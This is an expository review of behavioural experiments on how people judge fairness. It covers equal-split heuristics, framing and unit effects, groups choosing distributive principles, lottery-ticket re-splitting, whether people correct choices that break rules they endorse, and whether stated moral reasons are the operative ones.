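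Some answers depended on whether people gained or lost. In one question, asked in words, everyone's income rose by the same sum, and in the next it fell by that sum. In both samples, 19% of the students gave conflicting answers to the two questions. An interviewee who had done so said that logically inequality should stay the same, but that she felt it would rise if people who had lived peacefully now had to count every penny. She was also thinking about how people would get on with one another.

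### A fair schedule and a disputed day off

About half of the 51 healthcare workers in *Fairness and Decision-making in Collaborative Shift Scheduling Systems* wrote only about equality when they described fair shifts. Each of the 51 also judged 18 short stories in which they and a colleague wanted the same day off. The stories used three kinds of argument for who should get it. One was need, such as a doctor's appointment or a friend's wedding. Another was equality, when one of them had recently had few wishes granted or few weekends free. The third was reward, when one of them kept standing in for sick colleagues or had just worked exhausting shifts.

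The workers rated the fairness of each decision from 1 to 7. Decisions based on need averaged 5.06, those based on equality 4.57 and those based on reward 4.11. The workers gave the lowest ratings, averaging 4.07, when someone with a need lost. The group had mostly described fairness as equality but then rated decisions based on need as fairer. Nobody had mentioned reward in writing, yet decisions based on it scored slightly above the middle of the scale.

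These are averages, so the people who wrote about need could account for part of the preference for it, but probably not all of it. If the differences between each person's ratings followed a bell curve, roughly two thirds of the workers rated need above equality, and they would have to include some who had written only about equality.

That isn't necessarily a contradiction. One of three nurses interviewed beforehand said colleagues get upset when one person has a single weekend off and another has three. The same nurse thought a doctor's appointment should take priority over a hairdresser's appointment. Both views fit the rule "everyone gets the same amount of free time over the month, but on any given day the person who needs it most goes first". Someone who writes "everyone should be treated equally" may be thinking of the whole schedule, while the dispute is about one day.

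### Splitting the profit or splitting the bill

"Split it equally" is easy to state, but it doesn't specify what to split. In *What's Fair? It Depends on How You Phrase the Question*, Harris and Joyce (1980) asked people how business partners who had brought in different amounts should settle their accounts. People who had to divide the profits tended to give each partner the same profit. People who had to divide the expenses tended to charge each partner the same amount, even though this left the partners with unequal profits.

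Suppose Dana, Eli and their friend Fay run a market stall. They sell $120 worth of goods between them and owe $60 for the stall.

| Partner | Sales | Pays, if profits are equal | Keeps, if profits are equal | Pays, if expenses are equal | Keeps, if expenses are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | $50 | $30 | $20 | $20 | $30 |
| Eli | $40 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Fay | $30 | $10 | $20 | $20 | $10 |

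Deciding what each partner pays also decides what each keeps, so the two questions are equivalent. But Fay ends up with twice as much money if the question is about profits. Each partner could also pay half of what they sold, an equal rate that leaves both expenses and profits unequal.

Everyone in such an experiment may be using the same explicit rule. If asked why, both groups could truthfully answer "I split it equally". Michaelson (2015), in *Biases in choices about fairness*, cites Harris and Joyce for the idea of an "equality heuristic", a desire for equal outcomes that guides people in many settings. On this view, the rule is real but incomplete in the same way as Aristotle's formula for proportional shares.

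The less flattering interpretation is that people equalize whatever quantity the question names, without considering how the result affects anyone. "I split it equally" would still describe what they did, but would not express a view about what the partners deserve.

Both interpretations predict the results in the table, but showing people all the columns would distinguish them. Someone who sincerely believes in equal shares will then notice that the rule allows two answers and will need a further reason to choose, such as whether Dana worked harder or just had the better table. In that case, the original wording should stop mattering, because both groups now have the same facts. If people respond only to what the question names, the wording should continue to influence them.

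People might also apply a good rule to the wrong thing. In *Heuristics and biases in equity judgments*, Baron (1993) imagines that he can give ten lottery tickets to one nephew or one ticket to each of two nephews. He expects many people to insist on one each, even if the nephews will never find out, although this leaves the family with two chances of winning instead of ten. Baron, a utilitarian, thinks equal shares of money are often sensible because an extra dollar usually does more good for someone who has less, but this reason does not apply to chances of winning. He suggests that people divide the chances equally anyway because they know the rule but not the reason for it.

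### Scholarships in one stage or two

Michaelson tested whether the staging of a decision matters. He recruited 288 people in New York City parks and asked them to choose prizes for 100 high-school students they did not know. One choice was between giving 33 students $2,500 each and giving 34 students $2,400 each, with nothing for the rest. Of the 96 people who answered this question, 78% chose the second option, although it was worth $900 less in total.

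Another 96 people read that 66 students would lose in the first round. The participants could then give 33 of the remaining 34 students $2,500 and the other one nothing, or give all 34 $2,400. The final results were the same as in the one-stage version, but 91% chose the package with 34 winners. The two-stage version presented a smaller group that people could make equal, whereas neither package in the one-stage version made the whole group equal, because most students got nothing.

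Someone could still defend treating the versions differently if their rule is about how the students will feel. Michaelson's instructions said that the game would take place in public, and it may be more painful to be the only finalist who gets nothing than to be one of 67 losers. This defense doesn't work for someone whose rule is only about who ends up with how much money.

Michaelson also compared the one-stage choice with a version in which 66 other students got $2,400 whatever the respondent chose. Respondents could give everyone $2,400, or give the last student nothing so that 33 others could have $2,500, and 86% chose equality. Michaelson treats the rise from 78% as a bias, because the extra 66 prizes are the same in both packages, but we would expect it from people who use maximin and break ties by the largest total. Maximin favours giving everyone $2,400, but it cannot decide between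 the one-stage packages, because both leave someone with nothing. The rise could also easily be chance. Michaelson reports a p-value of 0.027, but an ordinary comparison of two groups of 96 gives about 0.13.

The size of the prizes made a bigger difference. When students could get either $1,000 gift cards for seven of them or $70 cards for all 100, 61% of people chose the equal split, but only 36% did when the amounts were $10 and 70 cents. Maximin in dollars favours the equal split in both cases. But 70 cents off a textbook hardly helps anyone, so people who care more about benefits than dollars could switch without being inconsistent.

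Michaelson's one question about losses had no matching question about gains. Every student started with $5,000, and either seven of them had to give $2,500 each to charity or all 100 had to give $175 each. Most respondents (88%) chose to share the loss. The amounts and purpose differed from the gift-card questions, so we can learn little from this result about whether people care more about equality when dividing losses.

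### Did people understand the question?

One objection to all these results is that people who gave inconsistent answers had misunderstood the questions. This applies especially to the income lists. Most of Jancewicz's interviewees did not notice the transfer, and some had marked "the same" to mean "I don't know". Several invented their own units, so an income of 1 might stand for 1, 100 or 1,000 zlotys. Baron makes a related complaint about fairness experiments, including the fruit problems. If a question leaves out how much good each share would do, the answers show how people choose without that information, and they might choose differently if they had it.

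Careless answering is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The students in the original study also compared each pair of these lists for inequality: 5, 5, 5, 10; 5, 5, 10, 10; and 5, 10, 10, 10. Of the 27 possible sets of answers, 14 are contradictory, such as calling the first list more unequal than the second, the second more than the third, and the third more than the first. According to figures that Jancewicz takes from Amiel and Cowell's book, 11% of the students contradicted themselves. If only students who guessed contradicted themselves, about a fifth of the students were guessing, far fewer than the 65% who did not accept the transfer from 7 to 4. But students who were paying attention could also have missed the transfer.

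A better test is to tell people that two descriptions are equivalent. *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments* (Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar, 2022) did this with units of payment. In one story, two students, Brian and Max, get a bonus for the same task. Brian gets 25 points worth $0.50 each ($12.50), and Max gets 15 points worth $1 each ($15). On a scale from -50 (extremely unfair to Brian) to 50 (extremely unfair to Max), people who saw the points gave an average rating of 3.4, while those who saw the dollars gave -17.6. On average, each group rated the bonus as unfair to the student with the smaller number in the unit they saw.

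Other participants saw the bonus in one unit and then its value in the other before they gave any rating. Their average rating was -3.4 when points came first and -11.1 when dollars came first. Stating the equivalence removed nearly two thirds of the difference, so some of it probably came from people failing to convert the units. But the rest remained even though both groups had the same information.

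The same thing happened when people set a penalty themselves. In the scenario, a government has fined one shop chain €75,000 for tax evasion, which is 50 days of its profits, and participants must fine a second chain that earns €1,000 a day. The average fine was €58,646 when they worked in euros and about €45,500 when they worked in days of profit. Participants then saw both fines in the other unit and could change their answer, which moved the averages to €55,303 and €47,980. At the end, 61% of participants endorsed the principle that such fines should take profits into account, even if the amounts then differed, but the unit had affected these people's fines too.

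Evers and colleagues also had pairs of people on a university campus play a bag-tossing game for money. The player who earned less per point then divided a bonus between the two. These players kept 57% of its value when they divided dollars but only 37% when they divided points. Even after an assistant converted the points to dollars, they kept 42%, so dividing the bonus in points cost them money. One player who had split the points evenly realised he was giving himself too little, but explained that "it just feels so wrong to not split the bonus evenly".

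Across the studies that let people revise their answers, between 36% and 74% left them unchanged. A person may sincerely believe that equal points are fairer than equal dollars, so keeping an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. But the unit each person saw was random, so such beliefs should have been about equally common in both groups and cannot explain why the groups still differed.

Exley and Kessler (2020), in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, found reversals in the same person's choices. Their 400 online participants adjusted the earnings of two other people, paid in small tokens worth 1 cent and large tokens worth 2 cents. Participants first had to correctly answer questions about how their choices would affect the payments. In one case, the first person had 140 small and 70 large tokens and the second had 100 small and 90 large, so both had $2.80. The participant had to take away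 80 cents, either 40 from each person or 60 from one and 20 from the other.

Taking 40 cents from each person leaves both with $2.40. If the participant must take small tokens, removing 60 from the first person and 20 from the second leaves both with 80 small tokens, but the first person has 40 cents less than the second. If the participant must take large tokens, removing 10 from the first and 30 from the second leaves both with 60 large tokens, but the second person has 40 cents less. A participant who equalises whichever type of token is being taken will therefore favour the second person when taking small tokens and the first when taking large ones, although the same three divisions of the money are available in both cases.

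In 28% to 48% of decisions where this conflict arose, participants equalised only the type of token they were dividing. Misunderstanding is very unlikely to explain most of these choices. When both people started with the same number of each token, 91% of participants chose the equal option. The pattern also persisted when Exley and Kessler screened participants for cognitive ability, raised the stakes or let participants' choices affect their own pay.

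Exley and Kessler suggest that people may be following a rule after all, which is to apply their principles of fairness to whatever they can easily control. This rule would explain why people equalise expenses when dividing expenses and small tokens when dividing small tokens. Following it is more demanding than always taking the same amount from each person, because people must notice what both people already have. Only 10% of participants took the same amount from each person in all 26 decisions.

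## People who adopt a rule first and then face cases

In the experiments with fruit, drinks and tokens, people made choices and researchers then looked for a rule that fitted them. Another approach is to start with the rule. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe experiments in which groups of five students agreed on a principle for distributing income, which then helped to determine their own pay. (They had published the first results with Cheryl Eavey in 1987.) The students read about four principles:

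- Maximise the lowest income. This is maximin.
- Maximise the average income. In a group of fixed size, this is the same as the largest total.
- Maximise the average income, but guarantee everyone a minimum, which the group must specify.
- Maximise the average income, but limit the gap between the richest and the poorest, again by an amount the group must specify.

The table shows a practice problem, with yearly household incomes. The averages assume that the five income classes are equally large.

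| Distribution | Lowest class | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $24,000 | $27,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| 2 | $13,000 | $17,000 | $20,000 | $22,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $16,000 | $21,000 | $24,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| 4 | $15,000 | $16,000 | $19,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

Maximin selects distribution 4, and maximizing the average selects distribution 1. A guaranteed minimum of $13,000 rules out distribution 1, and distribution 3 has the highest average of those left. If the gap can be at most $15,000, only distributions 2 and 4 qualify, and distribution 2 has the higher average.

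Each student had to pass a test on the principles and then practised on four problems like this one. In each, they picked a principle, drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed which principle to adopt, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. Students could also propose their own principles. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters paid the group from a set of incomes that fitted its principle; otherwise they picked a set at random. In most of the experiments chance also determined who got which income, so nobody could favour a principle because they expected to be rich.

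At three North American universities, every group that had to agree unanimously on a principle did so. Seven groups in Warsaw did not, but the experimenters there cut off discussion after five minutes and did not let a divided group try again. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, about three quarters chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum. Ten chose the highest average with no conditions, and only one chose maximin. The most popular principle was probably not just a compromise between people who wanted different things, because Polish students who ranked the principles on their own also put it first and maximin last.

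This result is surprising because maximin described most people in the hotel experiment better than the other rules Gates and colleagues tried. But they did not try a guaranteed minimum. In the table where each of their rules leads to a different drink, "the largest total that gives both guests at least 5" leads to drink 2, as maximin does. Some of the people the model assigned to maximin may therefore have wanted only to spare both guests a bad drink.

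The distribution that the popular principle selects also depends on where the minimum is set. In the practice problem, a minimum of $12,000 leads to distribution 1, which also has the highest average, while a minimum of $15,000 leads to distribution 4, which maximin also selects. The minimums set by the North American groups averaged between $10,269 and $11,272, depending on the university, and those set by the Warsaw groups averaged $19,733. Groups that adopted the principle in the same words could therefore have chosen very different distributions.

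The students gave different kinds of reasons. Some worried about poverty, and one wanted to make sure that "everyone at least has the basic things". Many thought that a high minimum would weaken the incentive to work. Others considered their own interests. One liked the guaranteed minimum because "you're not going to walk away empty", which sounds like the reasoning of the hotel participant who made the safest choice because they might be either guest. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote the philosopher R. M. Hare, who compares a guaranteed minimum to fire insurance. People insure against losing their house without necessarily wanting to make the worst outcome as good as possible whatever it costs.

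These experiments show that ordinary people can understand an explicit rule, argue about it and agree to live under it. They are weaker evidence on whether people use such rules to judge particular allocations. Even in the practice problems, the students picked a principle, which then determined the distribution. They never had to choose directly among the four distributions, so we can't compare the principle they favoured with the distribution they would have chosen without it.

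The vote was also the last decision for most groups, so they had no later chance to keep to the principle or abandon it. In some further experiments, after the group chose a principle or the experimenters imposed one, the students had the job of correcting spelling mistakes in difficult texts by the sociologist Talcott Parsons. The experimenters taxed the higher earners to bring the others up to the level that the principle required, and asked everyone to rank the principles again after each of three rounds. These rankings measure whether people still approve of a principle once it costs or earns them money, not whether they would apply it to a new case.

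### Splitting the tickets twice

People can also settle on a fair division and then face the same problem again when they know more. In *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020), students in San Diego each divided ten lottery tickets between two poor families in Kenya. A computer had already divided another ten between the same families, usually unevenly. The family with the winning ticket, out of all 20, received $10. The students had no reason to think one family deserved the money more.

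If the computer gave family A eight tickets and family B two, for example, most students gave A two and B eight, so that each family had ten. If the winning ticket was one of the ten a student had assigned, the researchers told the student so, but not which ticket it was. The computer's tickets could no longer win, so B held eight of the ten that could. Students then got an unexpected chance to change their split, and the most common choice was to give each family five.

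The researchers recorded 478 such pairs of decisions in their four main groups. In 44% of them, the student first equalised the families' total tickets and then switched to an equal split of the ten tickets that still mattered. In another 17%, the student equalised the totals and then did not change the split.

Each of the switchers' two decisions gave the families equal chances when it was made, but together they favor A. Half the time, the winning ticket is one of the computer's ten, and A holds eight of those. The other half of the time, the switch gives A five of the ten tickets that can still win. Someone who always switches therefore gives A a 65% chance overall (half of 80% plus half of 50%). B gets 35%, even though the first split was meant to make up for B's bad luck with the computer.

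Economists would usually call this time inconsistency. The first split already determined what should happen for every ticket that might win, so students who cared about the overall odds had no reason to change it after learning that one of these tickets had won. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that students may instead have followed a simple rule, such as "when people have unequal claims through no doing of their own, make the claims equal". Following this rule means equalising the totals before the draw and equalising the remaining tickets once the computer's tickets are worthless, so the switch would not be a lapse.

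### Would people stop themselves from switching?

If people regard switching as a lapse, they should want to prevent it. To test this, Andreoni and colleagues let 72 students revise their splits, then let them choose whether to give up the right to revise later ones. Students gave it up 41% of the time, insisted on keeping it 30% of the time, and said they didn't care the rest of the time.

These totals seem to favour the lapse explanation, but the students most prone to switching were the least likely to protect themselves from it by giving up the right to revise. Those who had switched from equal totals to five each at both earlier opportunities gave up the right only 17% of the time and kept it more than half the time. Those who had never revised gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps because they did not want to answer the same question twice. When students insisted on keeping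 the right, they revised 85% of their splits.

Some people probably saw switching as a mistake. The share of splits that students revised fell from 65% to 37% once they could restrict their own later choices, and people who only wanted to save time would not have revised much even without that option.

In a second test, 46 students gave instructions before the draw for what should happen to their ten tickets if one of those tickets turned out to be the winner. Anyone who cares about the overall odds should repeat the first split, which already covers this case. About two thirds of the first splits had equalised the totals, but only 16% of the instructions did, while 57% gave each family five of the student's tickets. A reaction to news of the draw cannot explain this difference, because the students had not heard any.

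This is good evidence that the typical switcher was following a rule, and what people wrote supports it. At the end, the researchers asked students what they had considered when making their first split and when deciding whether to revise it. Nearly all the switchers said that both times they were trying to give the families equal chances. Some wrote only "Same as before" about the revision, and nobody mentioned a tension between the two decisions. They also cared about the result. In a related version, students could add 10 cents to the prize by moving all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, and they refused 75% of the time.

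So the switchers could state a general condition that fits both of their choices, as we would expect from people with an explicit rule. But "give them equal chances" does not specify which tickets to count. The students seem to have counted the tickets that could still win at the moment they were thinking about, much as people who "split it equally" divide whatever quantity appears in the question.

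It is less clear that the rule makes sense. If a student always re-splits the tickets after learning that one of them has won, the first split affects nobody, because either the computer's tickets or the second split decides the outcome. A student who noticed this might still say that each split was right at the time, or might decide that the rule should apply to the lottery as a whole.

Andreoni and colleagues retell an example from the economist Mark Machina that shows how far the rule could go. A mother has one treat that she can't divide between her two children, so she flips a coin. The boy loses and asks her to flip again, arguing that she prefers a coin flip to simply giving the treat to his sister. She tells him that he has had his chance. If her rule were to remove any inequality created by luck, she would have to keep flipping. Most people would agree with the mother, so anyone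 who holds this rule also needs to specify when to accept the result of luck. Students in the ticket experiment never had to specify this, because they could not change anything after the final draw.

### Showing people that they have broken their own rule

None of the switchers had to decide whether to give up a rule or a choice that conflicted with it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave people this decision in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. Their study concerns choices between lotteries, not fairness, but it directly tests whether people want to obey a rule they have broken.

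The rules were six axioms, which are conditions for rational choice in economic theory. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. The polite guest violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who chooses A from A, B and C should also choose A when C is not available. Under dominance, people should choose one lottery over another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level and a better chance of reaching some.

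The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first saw each rule as a diagram with a short description and decided whether to let it make a choice for them or choose themselves. This decision could affect their pay, so they had a reason not to endorse a rule they disliked. Next they chose between lotteries that the researchers had selected because people often break the rules with them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

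The researchers also included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose C over A. They wanted to know how many people would endorse any rule an experimenter showed them.

| Rule | Endorsed it | Conflicts with it | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer to the same question | 85% | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
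| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 83% | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | About 85% | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Their opposites | About 10% | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The two independence axioms concern mixtures of lotteries. Both say that a part which two lotteries have in common should not affect the choice between them.)

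Endorsing an axiom did not help people follow it. Those who had endorsed one broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when people saw that their choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed, they changed their choices far more often than they dropped the axiom. When the conflict was with one of the opposite rules, they more often dropped the rule.

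Suppose someone misspells a word and corrects it as soon as a friend points it out. She didn't follow the spelling rule when she wrote the word, but she clearly accepts it. Similarly, someone who breaks transitivity and then corrects the choice accepts transitivity as a standard for her choices, even though she didn't use it to make her first ones. A researcher who had only her first answers would wrongly conclude that she doesn't want her choices to be transitive.

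People recognise and accept the rule once they see it in words, but their choices do not fit it, which is almost the reverse of having a tacit rule. They may never have thought of the rule before, so a correction is better evidence of what they accept now than of what they believed when they chose.

### Revising to please the experimenter

People might also change their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to prevent this by letting people resolve each conflict in either direction or leave it unresolved. They also argue that anyone who just wanted to obey would have endorsed the opposite rules as well, and few people did.

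This reply answers the objection that people were blindly obedient, but not the objection that they wanted to look sensible. A student who sees "choose A over C" on one screen and "choose C over A" on another can easily guess which one an economics professor would approve of. People may have felt more pressure because they were told that their choices were "inconsistent" with a rule they had selected.

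The opposite rules may also have made endorsement too easy. Almost any normal rule looks attractive next to an obviously absurd one, and a short diagram doesn't show why someone might want to break a rule. Critics have suggested that this inflated the endorsement rates and pushed people towards the axioms when they revised.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, which tested only the independence axiom with 500 people, gives some support to these doubts. This time 75% endorsed the axiom and 25% its opposite. When people saw that they had broken a rule they had endorsed, they changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, whether the rule was the axiom or its opposite. If people revise just as often to obey the opposite rule, their revisions are not evidence that the axiom has any special authority. The researchers point out that online participants tend to pay less attention, so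 some may not have understood which rule they were obeying.

However, *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites a line of studies, starting with Slovic and Tversky (1974), in which researchers gave people explicit arguments for the independence axiom and many still refused to follow it. If people generally changed their choices to please researchers, these arguments should have persuaded them.

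### Two attempts to check the result

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the Ohio data one axiom at a time and accounted for many of the conflicts coming from the same people. They confirmed that people preferred every axiom to its opposite. But people were significantly more likely to correct their choices to fit the axiom than to fit its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. There were too few data to conclude much about some of the others. For example, only 5% of people had endorsed the opposite of "same answer to the same question", so hardly anyone could break it.

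They then tested the axiom about irrelevant alternatives in a new online experiment with 451 people. Again, more people endorsed the axiom (78%) than its opposite (51%). These figures add up to 129%, so at least 29% of people endorsed both, and many of them were probably agreeing with whatever they saw.

The main result held up online, but it was much weaker. People who had endorsed the axiom and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. In the Ohio data, the figures were 71% and 17%. This is fairly good evidence that some people will change their choices to follow the axiom, but most of those who broke it online did not care enough, or understand enough, to correct their choices.

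Bayle and colleagues suggest that people correct their choices when a rule is simple enough for them to see that they have broken it. The independence axioms and dominance, as Nielsen and Rehbeck presented them, involve mixtures of lotteries and are harder to apply. Some people who left their choices uncorrected may therefore have accepted the rule without seeing that they had broken it.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design to answer the critics. They left out the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let people review all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also used lotteries that give people a reason to break the axioms. Here is one of their problems on dominance:

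| Probability | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery K | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery L | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries have a 20% chance of paying €30. K has a 42% chance of paying €9 and L only 38%, so dominance selects K. But if the last column comes up, someone who chose K gets nothing and knows that L would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret could sensibly choose L.

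The main results come from 237 people at the University of Bonn, who each considered four axioms. On average, they endorsed the axioms 61% of the time, ranging from 40% for branch independence to 83% for dominance. People in Ohio had endorsed each of the four more often. Leaving out the opposite rules in Bonn may explain part of the drop, but the researchers also changed the label and how they presented the axioms, so we can't tell how much.

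Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and correcting the choices, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations in these two groups were intentional. This looks like the reverse of the Ohio result.

Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted, though. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had endorsed an axiom at the start. Herweg and colleagues also included people who had never endorsed it, so someone who rejected a rule, broke it and changed nothing counted as breaking it intentionally. Including them makes sense if we want to know how many people accept the axioms. But if we want to know whether people defer to the rules they accept, we should look at those who accepted them.

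Herweg and colleagues also report the intentional share among people who had endorsed the axiom at the start. It fell to 13% for dominance and to around 44% for both transitivity and the rule about giving the same answer twice, but was still 63% for branch independence. So people who endorse dominance usually side with it when they resolve a conflict, while those who endorse the other axioms are more divided.

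Whether people follow dominance also depends on whether they see that it applies. When the displays lined up the two lotteries' outcomes, 52% of people broke the rule at least once. None of another 112 people broke it when they saw the same lotteries with each one's prizes listed in order, which makes it easy to see which is better. Similarly, most of the students Jancewicz interviewed missed the transfer in the income lists.

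### What a test for fairness would need

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to study attitudes towards fairness. Among the experiments on inequality, Amiel and Cowell's questionnaire comes closest to this. Many students stood by answers that broke the transfer principle, so they seem to have given the principle little weight. But the researchers did not show each student a specific conflict between the principle and an answer and let the student choose which to give up.

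A study of fairness could do this with drinks or incomes. People would first decide whether to have maximin, the largest total or a guaranteed minimum determine their choices. They would then choose from tables in which these rules lead to different allocations, and finally see where they had broken a rule they had endorsed. They should also be able to amend the rule, which the lottery experiments did not allow. For instance, they could add an exception to maximin for very large gains.

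Fairness has an advantage over lotteries here because the researchers would not need absurd rules for comparison. Maximin and maximizing the total are both respectable rules and often lead to different allocations, so a participant who wants to look sensible can't easily guess which one the experimenter prefers. The instructions could also avoid the word "justice". Frohlich and Oppenheimer avoided it in one version of their experiment because critics thought students might be trying to please the experimenters.

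The researchers could then show some people where their choices conflict with maximin, and others where their choices conflict with the largest total. If people change their choices to fit whichever rule they are shown, they are probably complying, or have no settled view. If they change their choices to fit maximin but not to fit the largest total, they accept maximin as a rule their choices should follow. The researchers could also give them new tables a week later, without mentioning any rule, to see whether they had started to use the one they were shown.

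## Whether the reasons people give are the reasons they acted on

Suppose someone chooses between giving Dana 6 and Eli 9 and giving Dana 4 and Eli 12. She picks the first and writes, "I chose it because it was closest to equal." The reason fits her choice, since the gap is 3 instead of 8, but she may have noticed the gap only when she had to write something. A reason is operative if it helped produce the choice. The people who called their choice of drink "fair" or "equal" may have been giving an operative reason or just describing the drink.

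Psychologists have studied this problem mostly with moral judgements about harm and taboos, where they can compare the principle a person states with the judgements that person made.

### Three principles about harm

*The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) used stories that differed in only one respect. In some, a runaway boxcar is about to hit five people.

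| Case | What he does | How it differs from Evan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Evan | Pulls a lever that drops a man in front of the boxcar, so that hitting the man slows it down | |
| Jeff | Leaves alone a lever that would stop the man from falling | He lets the harm happen (action principle) |
| Dennis | Pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track but also drops a man in front of it there | The harm is a side effect, not the means of saving the five (intention principle) |
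| Frank | Pushes the man off the bridge | He touches the victim (contact principle) |

The researchers had 332 people rate such cases online from "forbidden" to "obligatory". Across 18 pairs, six for each principle, people on average judged harm more severely when someone caused it by acting, intended it as a means or touched the victim. The difference was statistically significant in 17 pairs. The researchers then asked each person to explain why they had judged the two cases differently, for up to five pairs in which their judgments matched a principle.

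| What the explanation did | Action | Intention | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that accounts for the judgements | 81% | 32% | 60% |
| Offered a principle that does not fit the judgements | 6% | 16% | 10% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 22% | 4% |
| Denied that there was a moral difference | 2% | 17% | 13% |
| Blamed a slip, or relied on facts not in the story | 10% | 29% | 32% |

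(These are shares of 526 explanations, and one explanation can count in several rows.)

Most people could state the action principle, as we would expect if it were an explicit rule. People's judgements followed the intention principle, but they usually could not state it, so it looks more like a tacit rule. With the contact principle, people often named the difference but did not want to defend it. One wrote that pulling a line had seemed "more passive" than pushing a man, but that this now seemed hard to justify. Someone who had consciously applied a rule about touching would be unlikely to disown it minutes later, so Cushman and colleagues think people worked out this principle only when asked to explain themselves.

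Some of the slips people reported were probably confabulations. Real misreadings and wrong clicks should have been about equally common for all three principles, but people reported them for 9% of the intention and contact pairs they had judged and only 5% of the action pairs.

The evidence for a tacit intention rule is incomplete, though. In one intention pair, the average ratings differed by only 0.28 points on the seven-point scale, and people varied so much that many must have rated the cases equally or in the opposite order. Some of those whose ratings fitted the principle must have done so by chance. They would have had no rule to report, so they would look just like people with a tacit one. The principles still differed after the researchers accounted for the average difference in each pair, but the researchers do not report whether the same individuals followed the intention principle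 across pairs. Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007) also studied this principle with a large online sample in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*.

Cushman and colleagues acknowledge that the design is better for ruling out an explicit rule than for confirming one. People saw the two stories side by side, so they could have found the difference between acting and not acting by comparing them. Someone comparing two allocations can just as easily see which has the smaller gap. The explanation "It was closest to equal" therefore shows that the writer can recognise equality, but it is only weak evidence that she was looking for it when she chose.

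### The comparison with grammar

Most English speakers would say "a big red house" and not "a red big house", but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives. Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* that describing people's sense of justice might be like describing a speaker's sense of grammar. The legal scholar John Mikhail developed this comparison into a theory that people judge an act by analysing its structure, including what the person caused and intended, much as a listener analyses a sentence. On this view, people could know many moral rules without being able to state them, and the intention principle is a natural example.

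Mikhail proposes a single mechanism. Cushman and colleagues object that their results suggest several, because people have conscious access to some principles but not others. This objection is not very strong. English speakers can state some rules of grammar, such as adding an "s" to make most nouns plural, but not others, and this is little evidence that they have two grammars.

Cushman and Young (2011) raise a more serious problem. They found that the differences between acting and not acting, and between means and side effects, also affect non-moral judgements, and that this helps explain their effect on moral ones. For example, people may see someone who pushes a man as more of a cause of his death than someone who fails to save him. They could then apply a rule that most of them could state, such as "people are to blame for the harm they cause". The tacit part would be how they think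 about causes, and a hidden moral rule would not be needed to explain their judgements.

Something similar could happen with fairness, if people whose choices fit maximin just find low numbers more noticeable than high ones.

### Judgements that survive the loss of their reasons

Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told people about an adult brother and sister who have sex once while travelling, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. When people said this was wrong, an interviewer argued against their reasons, pointing out for instance that nobody was harmed. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that 20% of people accepted the act at the start and 32% at the end, so 68% still condemned it. Many eventually said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. Haidt called this "moral dumbfounding" and took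 it as evidence that people usually judge by intuition and find reasons later.

Royzman and colleagues reply that people did have reasons, but the interviewer would not accept them. In their own studies, people tended not to believe the story's claim that the act was harmless. Someone may also think that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if it hurts nobody, and pointing out that nobody was hurt does not refute that reason. Such people may have said they had no reason because they did not want to seem stubborn. When Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone who endorsed either reason, only 4 of 53 people still seemed dumbfounded. After interviews about their inconsistent answers, only one of the four did.

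McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that a person can endorse a reason without having acted on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend John agrees, and adds that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded. Pat replies "Yeah exactly!", though he had decided not to go before John mentioned the crowd.

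They tested this with 110 people online. After reading counterarguments, 68 said that the siblings' act was wrong and that they could give a reason, 22 saw nothing wrong with it, and 20 said it was wrong but couldn't think of a reason. Royzman and colleagues' criteria left 14 people to analyse, none of them dumbfounded. But the criteria also excluded 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong. Those 12 had endorsed a reason for condemning the act but had not condemned it, so that reason did not decide their judgement.

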